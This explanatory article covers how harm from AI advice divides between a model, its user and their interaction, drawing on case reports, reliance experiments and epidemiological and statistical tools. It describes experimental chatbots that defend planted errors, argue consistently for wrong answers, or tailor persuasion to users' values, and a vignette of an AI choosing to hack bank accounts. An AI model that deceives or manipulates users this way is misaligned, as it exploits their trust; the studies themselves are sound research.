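# Attributing harm to the model, the user, or their interaction

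## The question and its terms

When someone is harmed while using an AI model, what the model wrote and what the person did with it usually both help explain the harm. Attributing harm means trying to separate these two parts and decide whether the harm is due to the model, the user, or only the combination of the two. The subject draws on statistics, psychology and law. It also matters in practice because developers and governments mostly judge safety by testing models without ordinary users.

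*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) illustrates the difficulty. It describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride, a component of table salt, from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital with bromism, a now-rare form of poisoning. His doctors later asked ChatGPT what can replace chloride. The reply included bromide, a suggestion the doctors recognised as dangerous but their patient had acted on. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

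Two readers got the same, or nearly the same, wrong answer, and only one acted on it. The doctors never had the man's chat log and could not tell which version of ChatGPT he had used. They also thought the swap he read about was probably meant for something like cleaning, in which case the answer was wrong only as dietary advice.

A laboratory study removes that doubt. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people a chatbot with planted errors, eleven for summarising an article and twenty for planning a trip to Copenhagen, and instructed it to stand by the errors if challenged. Some participants carried the errors into their finished work and others caught them. Since the planted errors were the same for everyone, the difference must come from the participants and from how each conversation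 went. The chatbot was still necessary to the outcome, because it supplied the errors that participants copied.

### Terms

A *model* is the trained AI network, which gives outputs in response to inputs. People usually use a model as part of a *deployed system*, which also includes an interface, instructions, memory and safeguards. GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a deployed system. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, while researchers on advanced AI typically assess the model apart from any particular application. For a self-driving car, the engineers ask about road layout and speed limits. The AI researchers ask, for instance, whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

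The *user* is the person who converses with the model and decides whether to act on its output. A *dyad* is one user paired with one model or deployed system. The back-and-forth between them is called an *exchange* here because "interaction" has a different meaning in statistics. *Over-reliance* means acting on a model's output when it is wrong and the user should have rejected it. Liu and colleagues measured it mainly by how much of the planted error remained in people's work.

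Tests differ in how much of the dyad they include. A *static evaluation* scores a model's responses to fixed inputs without measuring any effect on a user, for example by grading the bromide answer for accuracy and warnings. An *interactive evaluation* follows an exchange over several turns and measures what happens to the user, for example by recording what a sample of people with dietary worries decide to do after a conversation.

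Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, define interactive tests a little more loosely. They count a test as interactive if it tracks the turns of a conversation or measures the effect on the user, and they treat the difference between static and interactive tests as a spectrum. They add that it does not matter who performs the test, so a program that simulates a responsive user can be part of an interactive evaluation. People grading single replies are still doing a static one.

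### Three questions in one

"Whose fault was it?" combines three questions: what caused this harm, what predicts harm across users, and who should be held responsible. Answering one can leave the other two unanswered.

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) uses a lawsuit to distinguish the causal question about an individual from questions about people in general. In 2014, more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. They had to establish *general causation*, that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then *specific causation*, that it had caused the individual woman's diabetes. The court held that they had not established general causation for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, though it was open to considering the 80-milligram dose. In the two cases selected for closer attention, it held that nobody could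 establish specific causation.

These claims need different evidence. To forecast whether a woman on Lipitor will develop diabetes, a statistician can collect data on similar women who take the drug and count how many develop the disease. Once she has taken the drug and developed diabetes, both events are known, but it is still uncertain whether one caused the other. That depends on what would have happened to her without the drug, which nobody can observe. This is why *The Probability of Causation* (2017) calls the relevance of epidemiologists' testimony to any individual case "at best indirect".

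For the man with bromism, the causal question is whether he would have eaten bromide if ChatGPT had never mentioned it. He had already decided to give up chloride, had studied nutrition in college, and regarded the diet as a personal experiment. He might have found bromide some other way, or he might have given up and gone back to salt. His chat log would help answer the question, but even a complete log could not show what he would have done otherwise.

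The predictive question is how many of the people who ask a chatbot how to replace chloride go on to eat bromide, and how those people differ from the rest. A single case report is not enough to answer it. A trait that predicts harm also may not cause it. Suppose that trusting users come to harm more often than sceptical ones. They may also be sicker or bring riskier problems to the chatbot, in which case teaching them scepticism would prevent less harm than the difference in harm rates suggests. Dawid and Musio therefore distinguish forecasting from decision, which is about what would change if somebody intervened.

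Responsibility is distinct from causation, but in law it very often depends on showing that a specific act or event caused a specific harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. When a reporter asked OpenAI about the bromide case for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* (2025), a spokesperson pointed to the company's service terms. Those terms may affect who should answer for the harm, but not what made the man ill.

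Ordinary people also seem to distinguish somewhat between cause and blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants read about a user who tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, which it does. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 62 for causing the losses but only 47 for blame. They rated the user 82 and 87. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, participants rated the AI higher than the user for both cause (80 against 51) and blame (74 against 50). The story was invented and the AI in it did the hacking itself, so these ratings may not apply to a chatbot that gives bad advice for someone else to act on.

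### Two models, two kinds of user

A small table can show the structure of the predictive question. Its figures, all invented, give the number of harms per 100 conversations for two models and two kinds of user.

| Invented figures | Trusting users | Sceptical users | Average if 50% are trusting | Average if 10% are trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 2 | 7 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |

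Sceptical users fare worse than trusting ones with model B, perhaps because it attaches a warning to nearly everything. Trusting users heed the warnings and see a doctor, while sceptics dismiss them as boilerplate, including the ones that matter. Model A, by contrast, might write fluent, confident answers that are occasionally badly wrong, which sceptics check and trusting users accept.

A *main effect* is the difference one factor makes, averaged over all values of the other. With equal numbers of each kind of user, the main effect of the model is 2 harms per 100 conversations, since the two models average 7 and 5. The main effect of the user is 4, since trusting users average 8 and sceptical users 4 across the two models.

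If the effects of user and model simply added up, we could rebuild the whole table from these averages. The overall average is 6 harms. The average for model A is 1 higher and the average for trusting users is 2 higher, so trusting users of model A should have 6 + 1 + 2 = 9 harms. The table shows 12. The extra 3 are the *user-by-model interaction*, the part of an outcome that adding up the separate averages for user and model does not account for. Sceptical users of model B also have 3 more harms than this sum predicts, and the remaining two groups have 3 fewer.

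This is a *crossover interaction* because it is large enough to reverse the models' ranking. Model B is safer for trusting users, while model A is safer for sceptical ones. Many interactions don't reverse the ranking. If model B led to 4 harms among trusting users and 1 among sceptical users, the gap between the models would still depend on the user (8 in one group, 1 in the other), but B would be safer for both groups, whatever the mix of users.

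With a crossover, which model is safer overall depends on the mix of users. If *p* is the share of users who are trusting, model A averages 12*p* + 2(1 − *p*) harms, or 2 + 10*p*, and model B averages 4*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 2*p*. The two averages are equal when 12*p* = 4, so B is safer when more than one third of users are trusting, and A is safer when fewer are. A regulator's question about which model is safer therefore has no answer unless it specifies a population, even though every number in the table is known exactly.

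The mix also changes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded them 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% when they did not. So whether someone is "trusting" depends partly on the setting. The same person might belong in the left-hand column when asking about a diet, where bad results take months to appear, and in the right-hand column when asking for code that fails at once.

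### What the dispute is about

If harm belongs to the model, a good enough test of its outputs measures the danger, but if harm belongs only to the model and user as a pair, a test of the model alone is incomplete, however well it is done.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) most clearly states the case for attributing harm to the model. It writes the harm of content as *h*(out(*a*)), where out(*a*) is the text a model emits and *h* is a function that assigns harm to text. The formula has no term for the user, on the assumption that the same disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it. The paper applies this only to content. When a model takes actions, the harm depends on facts outside the text. For example, a command to delete a customer's account may be innocent or disastrous depending on whether the user had authorised the deletion. The bromide answer is hard to classify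 because it is text, but its danger depended on whether the reader meant to clean with bromide or eat it.

The best-known denial is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on AI Snake Oil. Their main example is a fraudulent email that urges someone to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that writes the email never receives it. A model that refused all such requests would have to refuse to write emails. But the essay is about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly set aside harms from over-reliance on flawed legal or medical advice. They say that studying models makes sense for those harms, so the essay doesn't support the claim that testing models cannot reveal the danger of bad advice.

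*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) supports the dyad more directly. The researchers collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had another AI model grade the advice for safety on a seven-point scale. Without information about the user, the advice scored about 5, "safe". When the grader saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same advice scored about 3, "somewhat unsafe". No one acted on the advice, so the scores estimate risk rather than measure harm. Scores dropped for all three models, which in the table's terms is good evidence that the user matters but rather little evidence of a crossover. A regulator who only wanted to rank the three models might not be badly misled by the scores given without user information.

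Model tests can also omit factors that have nothing to do with the user. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, concludes that a model can pass every benchmark and still do severe harm in a school that has not configured it for the pupils' age, which is a failure of the deployed system. Some of the children in these incidents were not users but the subjects of content that other people generated, so the harm also reached people outside the interaction between model and user.

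Most people, if pressed, may well settle on an intermediate answer. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, shifts the question from where harm resides to where to intervene, which is sometimes on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that static tests can identify toxic or illegal content, but for harms that work through the user they want experiments with people first. Once such experiments have tied a particular model behaviour to a particular effect on people, testers can check for the behaviour alone, using a cheap static test instead of a human study. How far they can trust this substitute depends on whether the people in the experiment resemble the people who will use the model. With a table like the one above, a wrong guess about that could be enough to certify the wrong model.

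## Over-reliance: what the model adds and what the user adds

Bad advice does harm only if the model gives it and the user acts on it. A static evaluation can measure how often each model gives bad advice, but this may not be enough to rank models by harm if users act on bad advice from some models more often than from others.

### What counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance is a behavior, which makes it different from trust, a feeling. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. The two are only loosely related. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much participants said they relied on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so their answers accounted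 for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed them.

One reason for the gap is that people can doubt advice and still take it. Liu and colleagues recorded mouse and keyboard activity while people worked with their chatbot, which planted errors in its answers. People who over-relied heavily often hesitated over an answer, asked a follow-up question and then accepted the answer anyway. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also follow advice to save time or effort. They distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment on one occasion, from dependence, a lasting habit of relying on the system instead of thinking for oneself, and either can occur without the other.

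Researchers use two definitions of over-reliance. The looser one is accepting a wrong recommendation, and the stricter one adds that the person would have chosen better alone. The man with bromism over-relied on ChatGPT by the looser definition when he ate the bromide, but whether he did by the stricter one depends on what he would have eaten otherwise, which nobody knows. The looser definition is easier to apply because it requires only the right answer and a record of what the model wrote and the user did. Neither definition implies carelessness, so a patient who takes a wrong dose that only a pharmacist would question has still over-relied.

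### Measuring it

Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can follow or override it, which gives four outcomes.

| | User follows the advice | User overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

Someone who always follows a model that is never wrong makes no mistakes, so a high rate of following advice is not in itself over-reliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that people can follow advice at the same rate and differ widely in accuracy. Suppose an AI system is right in two thirds of yes-or-no decisions, and people follow it two thirds of the time. If they override it exactly when it is wrong, they are right every time, but if they override it only when it is right, they are right just a third of the time.

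Accuracy can also be misleading, because people can become more accurate just by following advice "blindly" more often, as Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*. If a system is right 75% of the time and someone follows its advice a random 60% of the time, they make the right decision 55% of the time. If they follow it a random 80% of the time, they are right 65% of the time, even though they are no better at spotting errors and follow 80% of the wrong advice instead of 60%.

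Researchers therefore often measure the two rows of the table separately. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) introduced two measures, each ideally equal to 1, for experiments in which people answer once before seeing the advice and once after. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of people with a wrong first answer and correct advice who switched to the advice. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of people with a correct first answer and wrong advice who kept their own answer.

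These measures leave out everyone whose first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether they relied on it. This can change the result a lot. Suppose 100 people receive the same wrong advice. Forty had already chosen that answer and keep it. The other sixty had the right answer, and thirty of them switch. By a simple count, 70 of the 100 over-relied, while relative self-reliance is 30 out of 60. The simple count helps predict how often people will act on a wrong answer. Counting only the 30 who switched comes closer to measuring what the advice caused, since it apparently changed their answers.

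Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the simple approach and ten used the newer pair of measures. In twenty, people answered before seeing the advice, which helps measurement but differs from much ordinary chatbot use, where people ask because they have no answer yet. Twenty also used lay people or crowd workers, so their rates of over-reliance may be a poor guide to how doctors or lawyers behave.

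*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a more elaborate method. It compares participants with an imaginary decision-maker who follows the AI as often as they do, but chooses when to follow it as well as the available information allows. The gap between participants' performance and this benchmark shows how much they lose by failing to tell right advice from wrong. Any remaining gap between the benchmark and the best attainable performance comes from following the AI too often or too rarely.

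### Harm as a product

The harm from following bad advice depends on three quantities:

harm rate = P(advice is wrong) × P(user follows it, given that it is wrong) × loss

The loss is the average harm done when someone acts on a wrong answer. For simplicity, we assume each such act causes exactly one harm. The formula covers only over-reliance, so it omits cases such as someone coming to harm after ignoring good advice to see a doctor.

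Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and a better one is wrong 5% of the time. A trusting user follows 80% of wrong answers and a sceptical user follows 20%.

| Harms per 100 answers (invented figures) | Trusting user (follows 80% of errors) | Sceptical user (follows 20% of errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (wrong 10% of the time) | 8 | 2 |
| Better model (wrong 5% of the time) | 4 | 1 |

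The better model halves the harm for each user, and therefore for any mix of the two users. A static evaluation that only counted errors would rank these models correctly without observing any users. But it could not predict the amount of harm, because a 5% error rate leads to four harms per 100 answers with one user and one with the other.

### Interaction depends on the scale

Whether this table shows an interaction between user and model depends on how the difference between the models is measured. Switching to the better model prevents 4 harms per 100 answers for the trusting user but only 1 for the sceptical user, so there is an interaction when the difference is measured in points. Adding the average effects of model and user predicts 7.25 harms per 100 answers for trusting users of the weaker model, but the table shows 8.

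There is no interaction when harm is measured in ratios, because the better model halves harm for both. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so if the effects of model and user multiply on the original scale, they add on the logarithmic scale, with no interaction term.

Many studies of yes-or-no outcomes use a third scale, the *odds*, which is the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Moving from the better model to the weaker one multiplies the odds of harm by 2.09 for the trusting user and by 2.02 for the sceptical user, so the interaction on this scale is very small. A paper's finding that an interaction is or is not significant applies to the scale used in its analysis.

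The right scale depends on the purpose. A health service that can afford the better model for only some of its patients should compare differences in percentage points, because giving the model to trusting users prevents four times as many harms as giving it to less trusting ones. Ratios are more useful for asking whether the model and the user contribute separately, since the formula multiplies their contributions.

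A crossover interaction doesn't depend on the scale in this way. If model A does more harm than model B to one user and less to another, that remains true on any scale that keeps larger harms larger. Crossovers are therefore the interactions that matter when choosing the safer model.

### When the model changes the user's part

The assumption that a user follows the same share of errors from every model may be false. Suppose the better model writes so fluently that the sceptical user now follows 50% of its errors instead of 20%. Harm to this user is then 5% × 50%, or 2.5 per 100 answers, which is more than the 2.0 from the weaker model. The trusting user still suffers less harm with the better model (4 against 8), so which model does more harm overall now depends on the mix of users. If fewer than one in nine are trusting, the model with half the errors does more harm.

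This effect is limited because a model with half the errors does more harm only if people follow its errors more than twice as often. That can happen only to people who used to catch more than half of the errors, not to someone who already followed 80% of them. If the error rate fell from 10% to 1%, even the sceptical user could not be worse off, because following every error would cause only 1 harm per 100 answers. A reversal is most likely when the models have similar error rates.

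The share of errors a user follows can also rise without any change in how the model writes. Suppose half of the weaker model's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and the sceptical user follows none of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones, or 20% overall. If the developer fixes all the obvious errors, the error rate halves, but the share this user follows doubles to 40%. The user still suffers 2 harms per 100 answers, because the fixed errors had never fooled them.

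### Experiments on wording and content

*Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a model's wording can change people's reliance on it. In each of three experiments, 50 people saw a question and only the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. They gained points for relying on right answers, lost points for relying on wrong ones, and got nothing for choosing to look them up.

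In the experiment on confidence, participants relied on highly confident openings 95.2% of the time and on hesitant ones 9.6% of the time. Reliance also depended on the agent's earlier replies, an effect that judging a phrase in isolation would miss. People relied on the same moderately confident phrases 52.4% of the time when a usually confident agent used them and 57.4% of the time when a usually hesitant one did.

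Friendly greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" had a much smaller effect. They raised reliance by only 1.68% on average, although they made the agent seem much warmer. The later version, *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), covers nine studies with 450 people, and its abstract attributes a 30% increase in reliance to polite phrases. In the 2024 greeting experiment, however, 30% was the difference in reliance between participants who formed different views of the agent's competence. That correlation with perceived competence is much larger than the average effect of the greetings.

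The tenfold gap between confident and hesitant openings would easily outweigh a twofold difference in error rates. But these participants had only the question and the wording to go on, and never saw an answer they could check. The gap is probably smaller in real use, at least for people who know something about the subject. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect responses, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. So what a model adds to its answer can also help users catch errors.

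In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the advice itself. They asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. Participants then saw an AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choice. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw a conservative one from GPT-4o, without learning which model had produced it. Half of each group also saw a short rationale.

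81% of participants revised their portfolios, and about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into their final choices. The aggressive portfolio had 40 percentage points more in high-risk products than the conservative one, and the people who saw it ended up with about 14 points more in those products than the people who saw the conservative one. There was no correct portfolio, so the experiment measured influence rather than over-reliance.

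The study by Choi and colleagues still gives some support to treating the model's part and the user's part as separate. The recommendation people saw changed the direction in which they moved, but had no detectable effect on how closely they followed it. The rationale had no detectable effect either, with 41% of the difference carrying over when it was included and 32% when it was not. These estimates are imprecise, so a moderate effect is still possible.

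Users' beliefs about their own choices seemed to matter. Of all participants, 27% thought that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who were mistaken moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after participants had decided, so some may have been justifying their choice.

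The pension experiment doesn't show which of the two models is the better financial adviser. Choi and colleagues queried each model 100 times with the same prompt and used its most common portfolio, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o. Someone who asked either model once would probably have received a different portfolio from the one used in the experiment.

Arguments tailored to the user had a clearer effect than the pension rationale. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. When the AI framed its arguments around a participant's demographic details and values, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not, although the recommendation and evidence were the same. Participants did not rate the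 tailored AI as detectably more trustworthy or correct, so a survey of trust would not have revealed the change. People with less investment expertise also seemed easier to persuade, but this finding was exploratory.

To measure over-reliance, an experiment must show people advice that is sometimes wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Other groups also saw explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, or both.

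| Share of all decisions | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Overrode right advice (under-reliance) | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Followed wrong advice (over-reliance) | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 10.9% | 8.9% |

The fuller display raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%, mostly by getting people to agree with the AI more often. Under-reliance fell by 7.2 points and over-reliance rose by 2. The fuller display is therefore worse if following a wrong answer does more than 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which seems unlikely for used cars but quite possible for doses of medicine.

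Most of the effect of displaying the separate verdicts came from cases where they agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Displaying verdicts that agreed still raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. Again, the comparison depends on the scale. The effect was larger for wrong advice in percentage points (12.5 against 9.2), but in both cases it removed about a third of people's overrides.

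The figures for wrong advice are less certain, because they come from only eight cars for which the verdicts agreed and the overall advice was wrong. Taken at face value, they show that with a 25% error rate, people who saw only the overall verdict (with or without an explanation) followed 15.6 wrong answers per 100, and people who also saw the separate verdicts followed 18.8. A static evaluation of the model's overall advice would give both versions the same score, because that advice was the same. The error rate would have to fall below 20.8% to offset the effect of showing the separate verdicts. A slightly more accurate model that showed them could therefore lead people into more mistakes of this kind than the model it replaced, though one with half the errors would still lead them into fewer.

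## Can a harm be divided between two causes?

If a model is wrong 10% of the time and a trusting user follows 80% of its errors, the user makes 8 mistakes per 100 answers. It is hard to say how many of the eight are due to the model and how many to the user, because there would be no mistakes if either percentage fell to zero. The case for assigning all eight to the model is therefore as good as the case for assigning all eight to the user. Biologists have the same problem with genes and environment, and most of the tools for thinking about it come from genetics and epidemiology.

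### One harm, several causes

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a particular case of disease as an earlier event, condition or characteristic without which, all else being equal, the case would not have occurred or would have occurred later. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*. Several causes of the same case can pass it. When a participant in the experiment by Liu and colleagues copied a planted error, both the chatbot and the participant's failure to catch the error passed the test. The test determines whether each candidate was a cause, but not how much it contributed.

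People still tend to pick out one cause. Rothman and Greenland give the example of a light switch, which turns on a light only if the wiring, power supply and bulb all work. We think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to change before the light comes on. Similarly, a user is usually the last to act before bad advice does harm, which may be one reason the user seems to be the cause.

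The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) argues in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, that whether we can assign each cause an amount of the effect depends on how the causes combine. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to divide the inches of a man's height between his genes and his environment.

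Some harms can be divided, like the bricklayers' wall. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) discusses a standard example in which two companies pollute the same river, one emitting 80% of the pollution and the other 20%. Likewise, if a student's essay contains three errors copied from a chatbot and two of the student's own, the five errors divide three to two. But each copied error is a joint product of the chatbot that wrote it and the student who kept it, and can't be divided further.

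Lewontin distinguishes dividing a result between joint causes from deciding which of two alternative causes produced it. A geneticist can ask whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from many ordinary genes acting together with the environment, and at least in principle there is an answer. Whether the man with bromism got the idea of eating bromide from ChatGPT or from somewhere else is also a question about alternatives. But if he got it from ChatGPT, then the suggestion and his decision to follow it were joint causes, and there is no meaningful way to say how much of the poisoning was due to each.

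In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, retells his example. Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have done so if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot does all of the killing but makes no difference to whether Moriarty dies. Similarly, if a user would otherwise have asked another chatbot and received the same wrong answer, the first chatbot supplied all of the bad advice but made no difference to the outcome.

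Sober's other example is a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. We can say how much each force contributed, because each adds its own acceleration whether or not the other is present. We can't do this for genes and environment, although we can still compare how much difference each makes across a population. Sober concluded that "there is no such thing as *the* way science apportions causal responsibility".

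Philosophers still disagree about whether causes can contribute to an event to different degrees. Illari and colleagues describe an argument by Carolina Sartorio about two assassins who fire at the same moment, in one version where either bullet alone would kill the victim and another where it takes both. Each assassin contributes more in the first version if contributing more means coming closer to being enough for the death, but more in the second if it means coming closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no general way to choose between these standards, so she rejects degrees of causation.

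Illari and colleagues reply that degrees of causation can be useful without being unique, and that people judge them consistently. When winning a prize requires both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause. When either would be enough and both occur, they rate the more probable event higher. A harm that requires both a bad answer and a user who acts on it resembles the first case, so people may well give more weight to whichever was more unusual. Illari and colleagues accept that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility. Strassfeld, in *Causal Comparisons*, considers whether courts could still use such comparisons to apportion legal responsibility.

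### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists assign numbers to joint causes, but the numbers overlap. They often use Rothman's *sufficient-cause model*, in which each case of disease results from a set of conditions that together make it inevitable, but would not if any one were missing. The whole set is a *sufficient cause*, and each condition in it is a *component cause*. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and the same component can belong to more than one. The but-for test starts from one cause and is used to find its effects, while this model starts from sets of causes. Suzuki (2025) uses this contrast in *Unraveling Causality* to connect the two approaches.

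Components of the same set interact even if they act years apart. In Rothman and Greenland's example, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and much later the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. Bad advice from a model and a user's old distrust of doctors could combine in the same way.

Suppose that serious harm occurs at these invented rates per 10,000 users.

| Harms per 10,000 users | Safer model | Risky model |
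|---|---|---|
| User is not vulnerable | 1 | 2 |
| User is vulnerable | 2 | 10 |

Assume that the differences are all causal and that neither factor ever protects anyone. The rate of harm among vulnerable users of the risky model would fall from 10 to 2 if they switched to the safer one, and by the same amount if they kept the risky model but stopped being vulnerable. The risky model therefore accounts for 80% of their harm, and so does vulnerability. Epidemiologists call these percentages *attributable fractions*, and here they sum to 160%.

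The sum exceeds 100% because most of the harms needed both factors and so are counted once for each. Of the ten harms, one would have happened anyway, vulnerability alone adds one, and the risky model alone adds another. The other seven occurred only because both factors were present. The number that needed both could be as high as eight, because either factor alone might have harmed the same person, who would then be counted twice among the first three.

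We cannot tell from rates alone how many people are harmed only when two causes are combined. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine a group of two people. One falls ill after exposure to either of two hazards, and the other only after exposure to both. Each hazard alone makes one person ill, and the two together make two people ill. The rates would be the same if one person were susceptible only to the first hazard and the other only to the second, in which case nobody would need both to fall ill.

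Overlaps just as large can occur in real data. *Modern Epidemiologic Approaches to Interaction* (Schwartz, 2006) describes a study of depression by Brown and Harris. The risk was 1% for people with neither stressful life events nor problems with intimacy, 10% for those with only the life events, 3% for those with only the intimacy problems, and 32% for those with both. If these differences are causal, removing the life events would prevent 91% of the depression among people with both, and removing the intimacy problems would prevent 69%, which again adds up to 160%.

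Brown and Harris saw an interaction in these figures because adding the separate effects predicts a risk of only 12% for people with both problems. Their critics disagreed, because multiplying the effects predicts 30%. The attributable fractions overlap whether the effects are added or multiplied, even for the trusting user who follows 80% of a model's errors, where the effects of user and model multiply exactly. Halving the model's error rate would prevent 50% of that user's mistakes, and getting the user to follow only 20% of errors would prevent 75%, so some mistakes could be prevented by either change.

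Even when one cause accounts for a large share of harms, other causes can account for large shares too. Rothman and Greenland recall a 1970s paper by scientists at the US National Institutes of Health, which proposed that occupational exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics objected that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. Their objection assumed that each cancer has only one cause. A developer would make the same mistake if it showed that users could have prevented 80% of harms by checking the advice and concluded that its model was responsible for at most 20%.

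Vineis and Kriebel explain in *Causal models in epidemiology* that a cause also looks stronger when the causes it acts with are common. Replacing the risky model in the table with the safer one prevents about 1.1 harms per 10,000 users if 1% of users are vulnerable, and 3.8 if 40% are, even though the two models are the same in both cases.

### Making the shares add up

One way to make the shares sum to 100% is to use the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Each factor's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order of the factors. In the table, the quantity to divide is the excess over the background rate, 10 − 1 = 9. If the risky model comes first, it raises the rate from 1 to 2, adding 1. If it comes after vulnerability, it raises the rate from 2 to 10, adding 8. Its share is the average of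 1 and 8, or 4.5. The same calculation gives 4.5 for vulnerability, so the shares sum to 9.

The shares are equal because the *symmetry* axiom requires equal shares for factors that always add the same amount. The *efficiency* axiom requires the shares to sum to the whole, so each must be 4.5. If vulnerability alone led to 4 harms instead of 2, its share would rise to 5.5 and the model's would fall to 3.5. The method would still give each factor half of the 5 harms that depend on the combination.

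Shapley's two remaining axioms do not justify this equal split. One requires that a factor that never changes the outcome get no share, and the other requires that when two problems are added together, their shares are added too. Without symmetry, we could assign all seven joint harms in the original table to the model, for a split of 8 to 1, or all seven to the user, and still satisfy the other three axioms.

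The equal split is therefore a convention. It may be a fair way to divide a bill, but it does not predict how many harms a change would prevent. Replacing the risky model would prevent 8 harms, not 4.5. Northcott sees no need to give genes and environment half the credit each for a plant's height. A plant 145 cm tall would have had no height without its genes and none without its environment, so he credits each with the full 145 cm. He also credits the pair with 145 cm, so no cause gets credit for more than the total effect.

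### Dividing the variation instead

Geneticists who accept that one person's height can't be divided between genes and environment often ask instead how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with differences in genes, and how much with differences in environment. *Analysis of variance* treats each individual's distance from the population average as a sum. One part is the average distance for everyone with the same genes, another is the average distance for everyone in the same environment, and a third is the interaction between the two. The rest is measurement error and chance. The variance of each part is its average squared size, and the genetic share of the total variance is called *heritability*.

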